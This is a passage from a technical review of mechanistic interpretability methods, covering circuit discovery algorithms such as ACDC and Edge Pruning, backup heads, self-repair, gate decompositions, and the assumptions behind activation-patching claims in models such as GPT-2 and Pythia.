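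Pruning can remove real connections even when their effects don't cancel, if there are enough of them. Suppose 100 connections each contribute +0.01 and the threshold is again 0.02. Deleting the first raises the divergence by 0.0001, the second by 0.0003, and so on up to 0.0199 for the hundredth. Each increase is below the threshold, so pruning deletes all 100 connections. Together, the deletions shift the output by 1 and raise the divergence by 1, which is 50 times the threshold.

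The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final circuit. In the Python example, ACDC made 1,343 deletions at a threshold of 0.095, so the divergence could have reached about 128. It was actually 1.2, so most deletions must have increased it by far less than the threshold or offset one another.

Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that violate the assumption behind giving each connection a single score. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy on IOI at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Testing connections one at a time in the full model would discard all three, for much the same reason that such tests miss backup heads and inputs to OR gates.

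### Testing the remedies

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy. At 0.005, ACDC would keep both the +0.1 and the −0.2 connection in either order. But it could still drop both connections if their contributions were +0.05 and −0.1. Deleting the first would raise ACDC's metric by 0.0025, and deleting the second would then not raise it further, although deleting the second alone would raise it by 0.01. A lower threshold also produces a larger circuit, such as the one with 443 connections on IOI.

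Conmy and colleagues tried deleting a connection only if doing so changed the measure little in either direction. This should protect negative heads, since removing one changes the logit difference a lot. It would also solve the order example if the measure were the output itself, because removing the −0.2 connection always shifts the output by 0.2, but not if the measure were the divergence, where the change is 0. On IOI, however, the rule did worse than using KL divergence, and worse even than the ordinary rule with logit difference.

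A related rule may do better when each test starts from the intact model, because earlier errors then can't offset later ones. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tests heads this way, using path patching, and selects a head if the size of its effect, positive or negative, stands out by a set number of standard deviations. It introduces this method partly because automated searches can omit components that lower performance. However, it averages the logit difference over prompts, so it can still miss a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

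When researchers try several orders to address order dependence, the result depends on how they combine the circuits. *LAWFUL* (2026) tries eight random orders of deletion and returns the smallest circuit. In the order example, this would favour the circuit that omits both connections. Keeping every connection that survives in at least one order would be safer here, but it would produce a larger circuit.

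*LAWFUL* also limits the total loss of performance instead of the loss at each step. This solves the problem of many small connections, because with a total limit of 0.02 the search could delete only 14 of the 100 before it had to stop. But it makes the order example worse. The search keeps the −0.2 connection if it tests that one first. However, once the +0.1 connection is gone, removing the −0.2 connection leaves the total loss at 0.01. A search that continues until it can remove nothing more will delete the −0.2 connection, whatever the order.

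Training all the gates together removes the order of testing, but it still rewards offsetting errors, as ACDC does. Suppose the training objective is the divergence plus a penalty c for each connection kept. Keeping both connections gives 2c, keeping only the −0.2 connection gives 0.01 + c, and deleting both gives 0.01. If c is above 0.005, deleting both minimizes the objective. Different random starts also give different circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with KL divergence, 226 connections appeared in every circuit and 787 in at least one. With an objective that rewarded only the correct answer, the figures were 35 and 644.

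*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) replaced the usual greedy selection of scored connections with integer programming, which can find the set with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but circuit faithfulness did not. This suggests that the scores are a poor guide to which connections matter, a problem that better selection can't correct.

Combining a generous threshold with a more careful second stage has had some success. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, focusing on the IOI heads that stop the model from repeating the subject's name. Edge attribution patching gave these heads low scores and lost some of them when removing about 94 per cent of connections. The researchers instead used it to discard only the lowest-scoring connections, then trained gates on the rest, which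 kept all four of the heads they were looking for. This took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for gates alone and 4 for attribution alone. They tested only one task on GPT-2 Small, and the first stage would still discard a connection with an estimate of exactly zero.

A researcher can also check a finished ACDC circuit by retesting every deleted connection individually in the intact model. For GPT-2 Small, this roughly doubles the number of tests. The retest would reveal the −0.2 connection, because removing it from the intact model changes the metric by 0.04. It would miss the three connections that Chen and colleagues found, because removing only one of them hardly changes the model's output.

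## Backup components and self-repair in trained networks

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes three connections in GPT-2 that compensate for one another. Researchers have found close compensation in many language models, although the argument that exact cancellation has zero volume suggests it should be rare. The way training works helps explain why it occurs.

### Why training is not a random draw

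Training adjusts each weight based on the current values of the others. Suppose that an input x affects the output along two paths, with effects a and b, and that the best prediction ignores x. The training error due to x is then proportional to (a + b)². Its slope is the same with respect to a and b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step and preserves their difference. Starting from a = 3 and b = −1, it ends at a = 2 and b = −2. Almost any other starting point also leads to two non-zero effects that cancel exactly, which would have zero probability if the weights were random.

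Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, would slowly shrink both effects in this example. In real models, opposition between components can grow despite weight decay. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, and some pairs of layers reached −0.4. If both vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one added.

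In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training, had appeared by 21 per cent and then grew stronger. The opposition is only partial, so it isn't an exact violation of the faithfulness assumption. But it is too regular to come from independent random vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similarity below −0.1 between such vectors would be a six-sigma event. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, although it compensates in another way.

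### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The original study of the IOI task in GPT-2 Small found three name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads, which do more of this copying when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these heads again. Removing all three name movers lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to that preference rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

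To check that the backup heads were responsible, the researchers removed the name movers again but froze the backup heads at their original outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added. This suggests that other components adjusted in turn.

The people who discovered the backup heads suspected that dropout had caused them. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the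 model's original top answer.

A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late perceptrons, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The paper offers an untested conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness even without dropout.

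### How complete is the repair?

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads while models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as how much of a head's direct contribution the output keeps after the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

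Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery still mostly works when repair is incomplete, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even at a fraction of their true effect. They accept that components near a threshold could be misclassified.

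Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before producing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head raises the scaling factor by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

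Recent work suggests that self-repair can weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The study removed heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI prompts and compared the models where the lost direct contribution was 0.5. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, regained about 0.55, so its preference for the correct name ended slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, regained about 0.12.

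Much of the difference came from negative heads. In the smallest model, they normally subtracted about 1.1 from the preference for the correct name, and they subtracted less once the retrieving heads were removed. In the largest model, they normally subtracted only 0.2, so subtracting less could offset little of the loss. Removing heads therefore understates their importance less in the larger models on this task. But even 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the trend may not hold for other tasks.

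### Do backup components switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating response is already at work in the intact model, whereas the word "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another fails. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict.

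Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal in steps. A dose of +1 left the signal unchanged, 0 removed the difference between true and false, and −1 replaced the signal with the one from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much various later neurons and other small units supported the verdict. A component that switched on after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. The responses were instead close to straight lines:

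contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning they supported the verdict more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at +½ and −½ fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

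This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for one kind of question and for units chosen because they write words related to truth. But a component with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. With a baseline of 1 and a slope of −0.4, it contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small already supported the correct name before anyone removed the name movers.

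The dispute has limited importance for causal analysis. Removing an early component changes the inputs to later components but not their equations, whether those components respond linearly or with a sudden jump. In both cases, the total effect of the removal combines the early component's own contribution with the later components' response to its absence.

### Sound and faulty mechanisms in bracket matching

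Components can also work against each other without either responding to the other. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close brackets in code. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three closing brackets, which the models represent as a single token. All seven models were always right when the code needed one or two closing brackets, but the four GPT-2 models always failed when it needed four.

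Rai and colleagues estimated which token each attention head and neuron promoted. In CodeLlama-7b, one head promoted the right number of brackets almost every time, while the whole model was right only 96 per cent of the time. Many other components promoted the right token in some cases but also promoted wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models fail when faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones, and they tested this by amplifying the most reliable heads. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy with three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 per cent.

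This shows that the model already contained heads that could produce the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what caused the errors, because the intervention strengthened sound components instead of removing faulty ones. The choice of measure can also hide a cause. If a model's accuracy is 0, removing a sound head leaves it at 0, even though the head raises the correct token's score. Pythia-6.9b had two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and amplifying either set was enough to raise accuracy to about 100 per cent.

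### Redundancy, repair and opposition

Redundancy means that either of two components is enough. In active repair, a later component changes its output to make up for a missing one. In opposition, components push the network's output in different directions. The table compares these patterns for an early component a, which equals 1 on some prompt, and a later component b.

| Pattern | Later component | Output | Intact output | Output without a | Output without a, b frozen at its intact value |
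|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | b = 1 | the larger of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active repair | b = 1 − a | a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposition | b = −0.7a | a + b | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |

With active repair, component a adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through component b. The two effects cancel, so repair violates intervention faithfulness in the same way as the worked example with x, h and y. The leave-one-out test still works, because freezing b reveals the full direct effect of a. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness also holds, since it doesn't require the output to respond to a when b isn't frozen.

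Because b opposes a, the measured effect of a falls from 1 to 0.3. The faithfulness assumption still holds in its ordinary form, but a method that ignores effects below 0.5 would miss a. If b were −a, it would cancel a exactly.

Redundancy can hide a component's effect without any cancellation. Suppose a later unit adds two nonnegative activations, a and b, and caps the result at 1. Whenever b is at least 1, changing a has no effect on the unit's output, even if b is frozen. The effect of a appears only when b is set to a lower value, such as 0. Redundancy therefore violates the assumption behind pruning, that removing an important connection from the intact network will noticeably change the output. The zero-volume argument doesn't rule this out, because redundancy occurs across a whole range of weights and doesn't depend on a precise balance.

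### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller connects these problems to older puzzles about causation. Suppose rocks thrown by Suzy and Billy hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, her rock pre-empts his. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of pre-emption. Researchers can find pre-empted causes by first removing the known causes, but with overdetermination they may have no known cause to start from.

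In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The three connections in GPT-2 come close, because the model stays accurate when any one of them is removed. The two sets of heads in Pythia-6.9b are less clear evidence, since each was enough only after it was amplified.

Chains of dependence cause a different problem, because dependence is not transitive. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder rolling, and the survival depends on the ducking. Yet the survival doesn't depend on the boulder rolling, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

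This is another case of two paths that cancel. The boulder endangers the hiker directly and protects them by making them duck. Adding or removing the boulder reveals the danger if we hold the hiker upright, but not if we keep them ducked. For the same reason, a researcher who tests only whether each component affects the final output can miss an early link in a causal chain, even when every link is real.

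Mueller's case in Pythia 70M shows that such a test can miss chains of features. The published circuit for numbered lists left out the chain from number detectors described earlier. It also left out a chain that ran from features that respond to any comma, to features for commas inside lists of numbers, to features for both the commas and the items in such lists. The case doesn't establish that paths cancelled, because an effect that shrinks at each step could also fall below the threshold by the time it reaches the output.

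Dependence carries through a chain from A to B to C if B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller expects single neurons and attention heads to meet these conditions rarely, since many others work in parallel. The whole residual stream after a layer lies on every path, but a single head can't give it every possible value.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Activation patching can run in two directions. Noising starts with a clean run and inserts a value from a corrupted one, while denoising starts with the corrupted run and inserts a clean value. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why the direction matters. They describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate, and they illustrate them with two heads that each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If x is the sum of the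 heads' outputs, a later unit can compute:

- AND: max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only when both heads are on
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 when at least one head is on
- ADDER: max(0, x), which rises with each head

Noising either input of an AND gate changes the result from 1 to 0, so noising finds both connections. Denoising one input does nothing, because the other is still off. With an OR gate, noising one input leaves the result at 1, but denoising one raises it from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both connections. Either method finds every input of an ADDER gate.

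Most circuit-discovery methods use noising. ACDC deletes whichever input of an OR gate it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become essential. Edge attribution patching misses both inputs because it estimates each effect from a gradient in the clean run. When both inputs are on, a small change in either doesn't affect the gate's output, so the gradient is zero.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. For this to work, the two searches must return about the same number of connections. If noising returns far more, for example, many ADDER connections will get the AND label.

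They tested the combination on GPT-2 Small with ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning, on three tasks and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits left out fewer alternative routes. The combined circuits were also more consistent across random seeds. Over 30 seeds on IOI, with 1,000 connections per circuit, the average number of connections on which two circuits differed fell by 21.8 for ACDC and 89.6 for Edge Pruning. It fell by only 4.7 for edge attribution patching, which misses OR gates instead of choosing one of their inputs.

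Noising alone produced circuits about as faithful as those from noising and denoising combined, except with edge attribution patching, where the combination did better. Denoising alone did worse. We would expect this if a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the model's output.

The recovered gates also fit the heads' functions. Inputs to the same OR gate usually came from heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions, such as detecting a repeated word and finding the word before it.

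### Do all circuits decompose into these gates?

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, but they derive this from their definitions without a separate proof. The claim fails for exclusive-or. Raising an input never lowers the output of an AND, OR or ADDER gate, so it never lowers the output of any combination of them. But raising one input of an exclusive-or from 0 to 1 lowers the output when the other input is 1.

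Allowing negative contributions would fix this, because the exclusive-or of A and B equals A + B − 2 × (A AND B). But then the claims about what noising and denoising recover no longer hold. The table shows the combined method's results for several rules when every input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Rule | Clean result | One input noised | Corrupted result | One input denoised | Label |
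|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AND |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | OR |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ADDER |
| A exclusive-or B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ADDER |
| A − B | 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 or −1 | ADDER |
| At least two of A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

For exclusive-or and for A − B, the method finds both connections but misleadingly labels them as an ADDER gate. Noising both inputs has no effect in these two cases, while in a real ADDER gate it has a larger effect than noising one.

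ACDC can also delete both of two connections with opposed contributions when it tests them in sequence. In the earlier example, two connections contributed +0.1 and −0.2. The combined version of ACDC adds the increase in divergence from noising to the increase from denoising, so we can double the threshold to 0.04. Removing the first connection increases the divergence by 0.01 in each direction, or 0.02 in total, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second then causes no further increase in either direction, so ACDC deletes that too.

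The last row of the table is an OR of three AND gates, one for each pair of inputs, so the decomposition exists, and it involves no negative contributions. But neither noising nor denoising a single input has any effect, so a method that scores connections one at a time misses all three. The three connections in GPT-2 behave much like this, since the model still works without any one of them but not without two.

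Both tests also miss a perfectly dormant backup component. If its output is 0 in both the clean run and the corrupted run, copying it from either run into the other changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed, so no score that uses only these measurements from the intact model can tell them apart.

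### Why researchers can't test every combination

Testing components together would reveal all of these patterns, but the number of combinations grows too quickly with set size to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher could easily test. But the three name movers and eight backup heads form a set of 11, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size. At a thousand runs per second, testing each set on a single prompt would take about 300,000 years.

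Testing only small sets of components, or only large ones, can miss some of their effects. If more components can do a job than a small set contains, removing that set leaves at least one that can still do it, so the test misses the redundancy. A large set can hide opposition, because removing contributions of +1 and −1 together leaves the output unchanged.

Starting from components already known to matter takes less computation. Gong and colleagues remove a known set, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. For the name movers in GPT-2 Small, this takes 284 evaluations. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

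The result depends heavily on the starting set. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. They also tried the method on heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next heads of the same type in only five. Overdetermination may make it impossible to choose a starting set this way, because no single removal reveals a component.

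## Which activation values, prompts and outputs a test covers

Even if researchers could test every combination of components, each test would replace the original activations with particular values, run the network on particular prompts and measure a particular output. A finding of no effect holds only for those choices. Changing one of them can reveal a connection the test missed, or produce one the network never uses.

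### Natural and arbitrary values

Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, x − 10), so its output is zero unless x exceeds 10, and suppose x stays between 0 and 5 on all ordinary text.

| Replacement for x | Occurs on ordinary text? | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 |
| 4.9 | yes | 0 |
| 12 | no | 2 |

If a researcher copies values of x from other prompts, y stays at 0 however many prompts they try, but if they set x to 12, y rises to 2. The leave-one-out test therefore gives an arrow from x to y, because it covers every possible value of x, while activation patching with natural values gives no arrow.

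Testing a wider set of replacement values can only add to the connections found, because it includes every test in the narrower set. It misses fewer of the connections in the network's equations, but it also finds more that play no part in the network's normal behaviour.

Setting an activation to zero can give it a value that it never takes on ordinary text. If an activation x is always between 20 and 25, another unit that computes max(0, 10 − x) always outputs 0. Setting x to zero makes that unit output 10. Conmy and colleagues cite a similar argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages can take a network too far from states it could actually reach. They prefer to copy values from another prompt.

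Copied values can still form a combination that no prompt produces. Suppose activations a and b are either both 0 or both 1 on every prompt. A later unit that computes max(0, a − b) then outputs 0 on every prompt. Copying a = 1 into a run where b = 0 makes the unit output 1, although each value occurs naturally by itself.

Bleher's method of shifting the input avoids such combinations, because the unchanged network computes everything else. In this example, a and b would always change together, so the method would never find the unused connection. But it also couldn't hold one fixed while changing the other, as the leave-one-out test does to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

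Whether to count the arrow from x to y depends on the question. Someone who wants to prove that no input can trigger a harmful output should count it unless they can show that x never exceeds 10. An explanation of how the network completes ordinary sentences can leave it out, but that explanation may stop being true if the inputs change, for example if a user finds an unusual prompt that raises x to 12.

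### Zeros and corrupted values in ACDC

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with both kinds of replacement value. They scored how well it separated the connections in a reference circuit from the rest over a range of thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. For the three language tasks, the reference is the circuit earlier researchers found by hand. The other two tasks use small compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known.

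| Task | Values from corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Compiled: share of x's in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used values from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues report that zeros worked perfectly at any positive threshold. The scoring method uses the worst possible performance between the tested thresholds, so a score of 0.2 does not necessarily mean ACDC did worse than guessing.

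Tests that use corrupted prompts can miss parts of a circuit that depend only on position. To reverse a list of four items, for example, a network has to compute that the first position needs the fourth item. The result is the same for every list of four, so copying it from another list changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs to recover such components. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information without this extra step.

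On the language tasks, zeros did worse than corrupted values. In one comparison on the Python task, at the same threshold, ACDC kept 177 connections with zeros and 98 with corrupted values, but the larger circuit diverged more from the full model (3.35 versus 0.67). Success with zeros on compiled networks is therefore weak evidence about which values to use in a trained one.

### The choice of prompts

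The main IOI experiments in the ACDC paper used 50 prompts built from a single sentence template. A connection that has no effect on any of 50 prompts chosen at random from a template could still affect up to about 6 per cent of that template's prompts, at 95 per cent confidence, and its effect on prompts from other templates is untested.

Patching results depend on the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones. In IOI, the next word should be a name in both. A component that signals "a name comes next" would have nearly the same output on both, so patching it would have almost no effect, even if the model needed it to answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a circuit discovery benchmark that fixes the corrupted prompt for each example. This makes methods easier to compare, but a circuit's score still depends on which prompts are paired.

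Makou and colleagues tested what happens when the task stays the same and only the words change. In their main task, a model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should predict the sixth word. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated words with random ones, so the model has no pattern to follow.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts for each model in each of the five conditions. Finding the resulting 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

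They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Drawing new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. In this model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections found for a band appeared in all three of that band's circuits.

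The circuits differed much less in accuracy. In the four larger models, they were on average only 2 or 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. But in the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 72 per cent accurate on rarer words. A connection that ACDC drops after testing it on common words may therefore matter for rare ones.

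### Do different circuits reflect one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of the same computation. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Most of the attention heads that carry out the known copying procedure were in the core shared by all five conditions. In small transformers that they had trained to use two separate mechanisms, the method did find a clear difference, and the connections specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other.

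Two of their other tests are weaker evidence. One started with the core and added the connections described as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the gain carried over. But in every model, the gain on the band itself equals the whole accuracy gap between the core and the band's full circuit. This suggests that the added connections were everything in that circuit outside the core, including some that other bands share. Those shared connections could well help on the other bands too.

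The other test copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another in a different band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. The reported figures come from the layer where copying worked best, the last layer in two of these models and a late layer in the other two. By that point the residual stream may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

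The replacement values also affected the results. With values from corrupted prompts, the added connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The difference disappeared with zeros, and Makou and colleagues attribute it to the corrupted values. But with zeros, the added connections produced almost no gain in the three largest models, so there was little to compare. With average values, the advantage in those models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than with corrupted values but not statistically significant. A small real difference between bands therefore remains possible.

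A replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, also found that circuits with different connections worked on one another's prompts. There, circuits from common words usually transferred better to rare words than circuits from rare words did to common words, so the direction found in the copying task doesn't hold in general. The evidence favours one copying mechanism in each model. It also shows that a connection's absence from a single circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

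### What to measure, and where

Removing a component can change a model's output without changing the chosen measure. Suppose a model gives "John" a score of 3, "the" a score of 2 and "Mary" a score of 0, and that these are the only options. One component adds 2 to the score of each name. Removing it lowers "John" to 1 and "Mary" to −2, so the logit difference between the names is still 3. But the probability of "John" falls from 71 to 27 per cent, and the model's top answer changes to "the". KL divergence would detect this change.

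A test's result also depends on how it treats positions in the text. Makou and colleagues measured the divergence only at the last position, so they would have missed an effect on any other prediction. ACDC usually makes one decision about a connection for all positions at once. In the Python model, one head has two functions at different positions. The researchers who studied it by hand could distinguish these functions, but ACDC could not.

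A test's result also depends on how much of the network it leaves intact. The core that Makou and colleagues found looked far more accurate when they kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected ones. Someone who ran only the test that kept every outgoing connection could conclude that the unselected connections hardly matter, even though the test had left many of them in place.

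### What should papers have to state?

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should be more explicit about such choices. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to list the conditions under which its evidence supports that claim. They also want it to test at least one of those conditions and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For activation patching, they list three:

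- **Circuit completeness:** the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the measure reflects the causal property of interest.

Pathway exclusivity can fail even in a small example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. On ordinary prompts, u is 1 for France and 0 for Italy, while v is always 0. The output depends only on v. A researcher patches the direction halfway between the two coordinates, copying its value from a French run into an Italian one. This sets both u and v to 0.5, which changes the output. The change makes the direction look like the model's representation of the country, although the model never uses it on ordinary prompts. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues that found misleading results of this kind when patching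 directions in real models.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed such assumptions. Seven had no test or sensitivity analysis that could count against their claims. Five treated a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions this requires.

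A further audit of 30 papers, with two coders, also found no dedicated sections. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which rarely show what sections a paper contains, so this result was almost inevitable. They agreed only modestly about whether papers disclosed assumptions. Depending on how disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 papers substituted validation scores for assumptions.

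The first audit also seems harsh in places. It codes the ACDC paper as having no test that could count against its claims. But Conmy and colleagues compare two kinds of replacement value, and they run their methods on networks with scrambled weights to check whether the methods find circuits that don't exist. The audit provides stronger evidence that authors rarely state their assumptions in one place than that they ignore those assumptions.

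### Interventions and counterfactuals

The other position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al.), uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which distinguishes three kinds of question. Associational questions are about what goes together, interventional questions are about what happens when we change something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support a claim of the next kind.

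Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the interventional level, because it usually shows how a change affects a model's output on average over a set of prompts. But they argue that researchers often describe the results in counterfactual terms. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have said if its layer 5 activations had come from "The Colosseum is in".

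To answer such a question, a researcher normally infers the unobserved factors behind the original case, makes the change, and predicts the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps.

This gap largely disappears when a change to one run is fully specified, because the researcher can rerun the exact Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations in layer 5 and read the answer. The researcher doesn't have to infer any unobserved factors because, as Asiaee notes, the network adds no randomness of its own to the input.

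The gap returns when a paper reports only an average. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that averaging the counterfactual results for individual cases should give the interventional result for the population, but the individual results can't be recovered from that average. The gap also remains for claims about concepts such as honesty, for the reason given earlier. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as a research question.

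In the pilot study, 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims with valid scores could be read as too strong. A language model originally coded the claims under rules that treated "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual wording. Under a more lenient reading of such phrases, the figure fell to 47 per cent. The paper presents the study as a measure of how readers could misunderstand papers, not of how often the findings are wrong.

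### Assumptions or definitions?

Some of the things researchers should state, according to these papers, are better described as parts of the question than as assumptions. Joshi and colleagues ask for an estimand, the exact quantity under study, and an intervention class, the set of changes that define it. Neither can be true or false. For example, a researcher can run an experiment to measure how much the logit difference changes on a given set of prompts when a head's output is replaced with its output on a given set of corrupted prompts. The faithfulness assumption is different because it is a claim about the system that can be wrong.

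Whether metric sufficiency is an assumption depends on what a paper claims to explain. If the paper claims to explain only the logit difference, metric sufficiency is true by definition. If it claims to explain how the model identifies the indirect object, metric sufficiency is an assumption that could fail, as it could with the component that supports both names equally. Similarly, in the threshold unit example, the claim "x does not affect y" needs a further assumption unless it is restricted to values of x between 0 and 5.

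Pathway exclusivity is an assumption about the network that supports inferring from a measured effect that the model uses a connection, whereas the faithfulness assumption supports inferring from the lack of a measured effect that there is no connection. Circuit completeness is closer to the faithfulness assumption because it rules out missing pathways. But researchers can test completeness by intervening on the components outside the circuit, and they have to assume it only for the cases they don't test.

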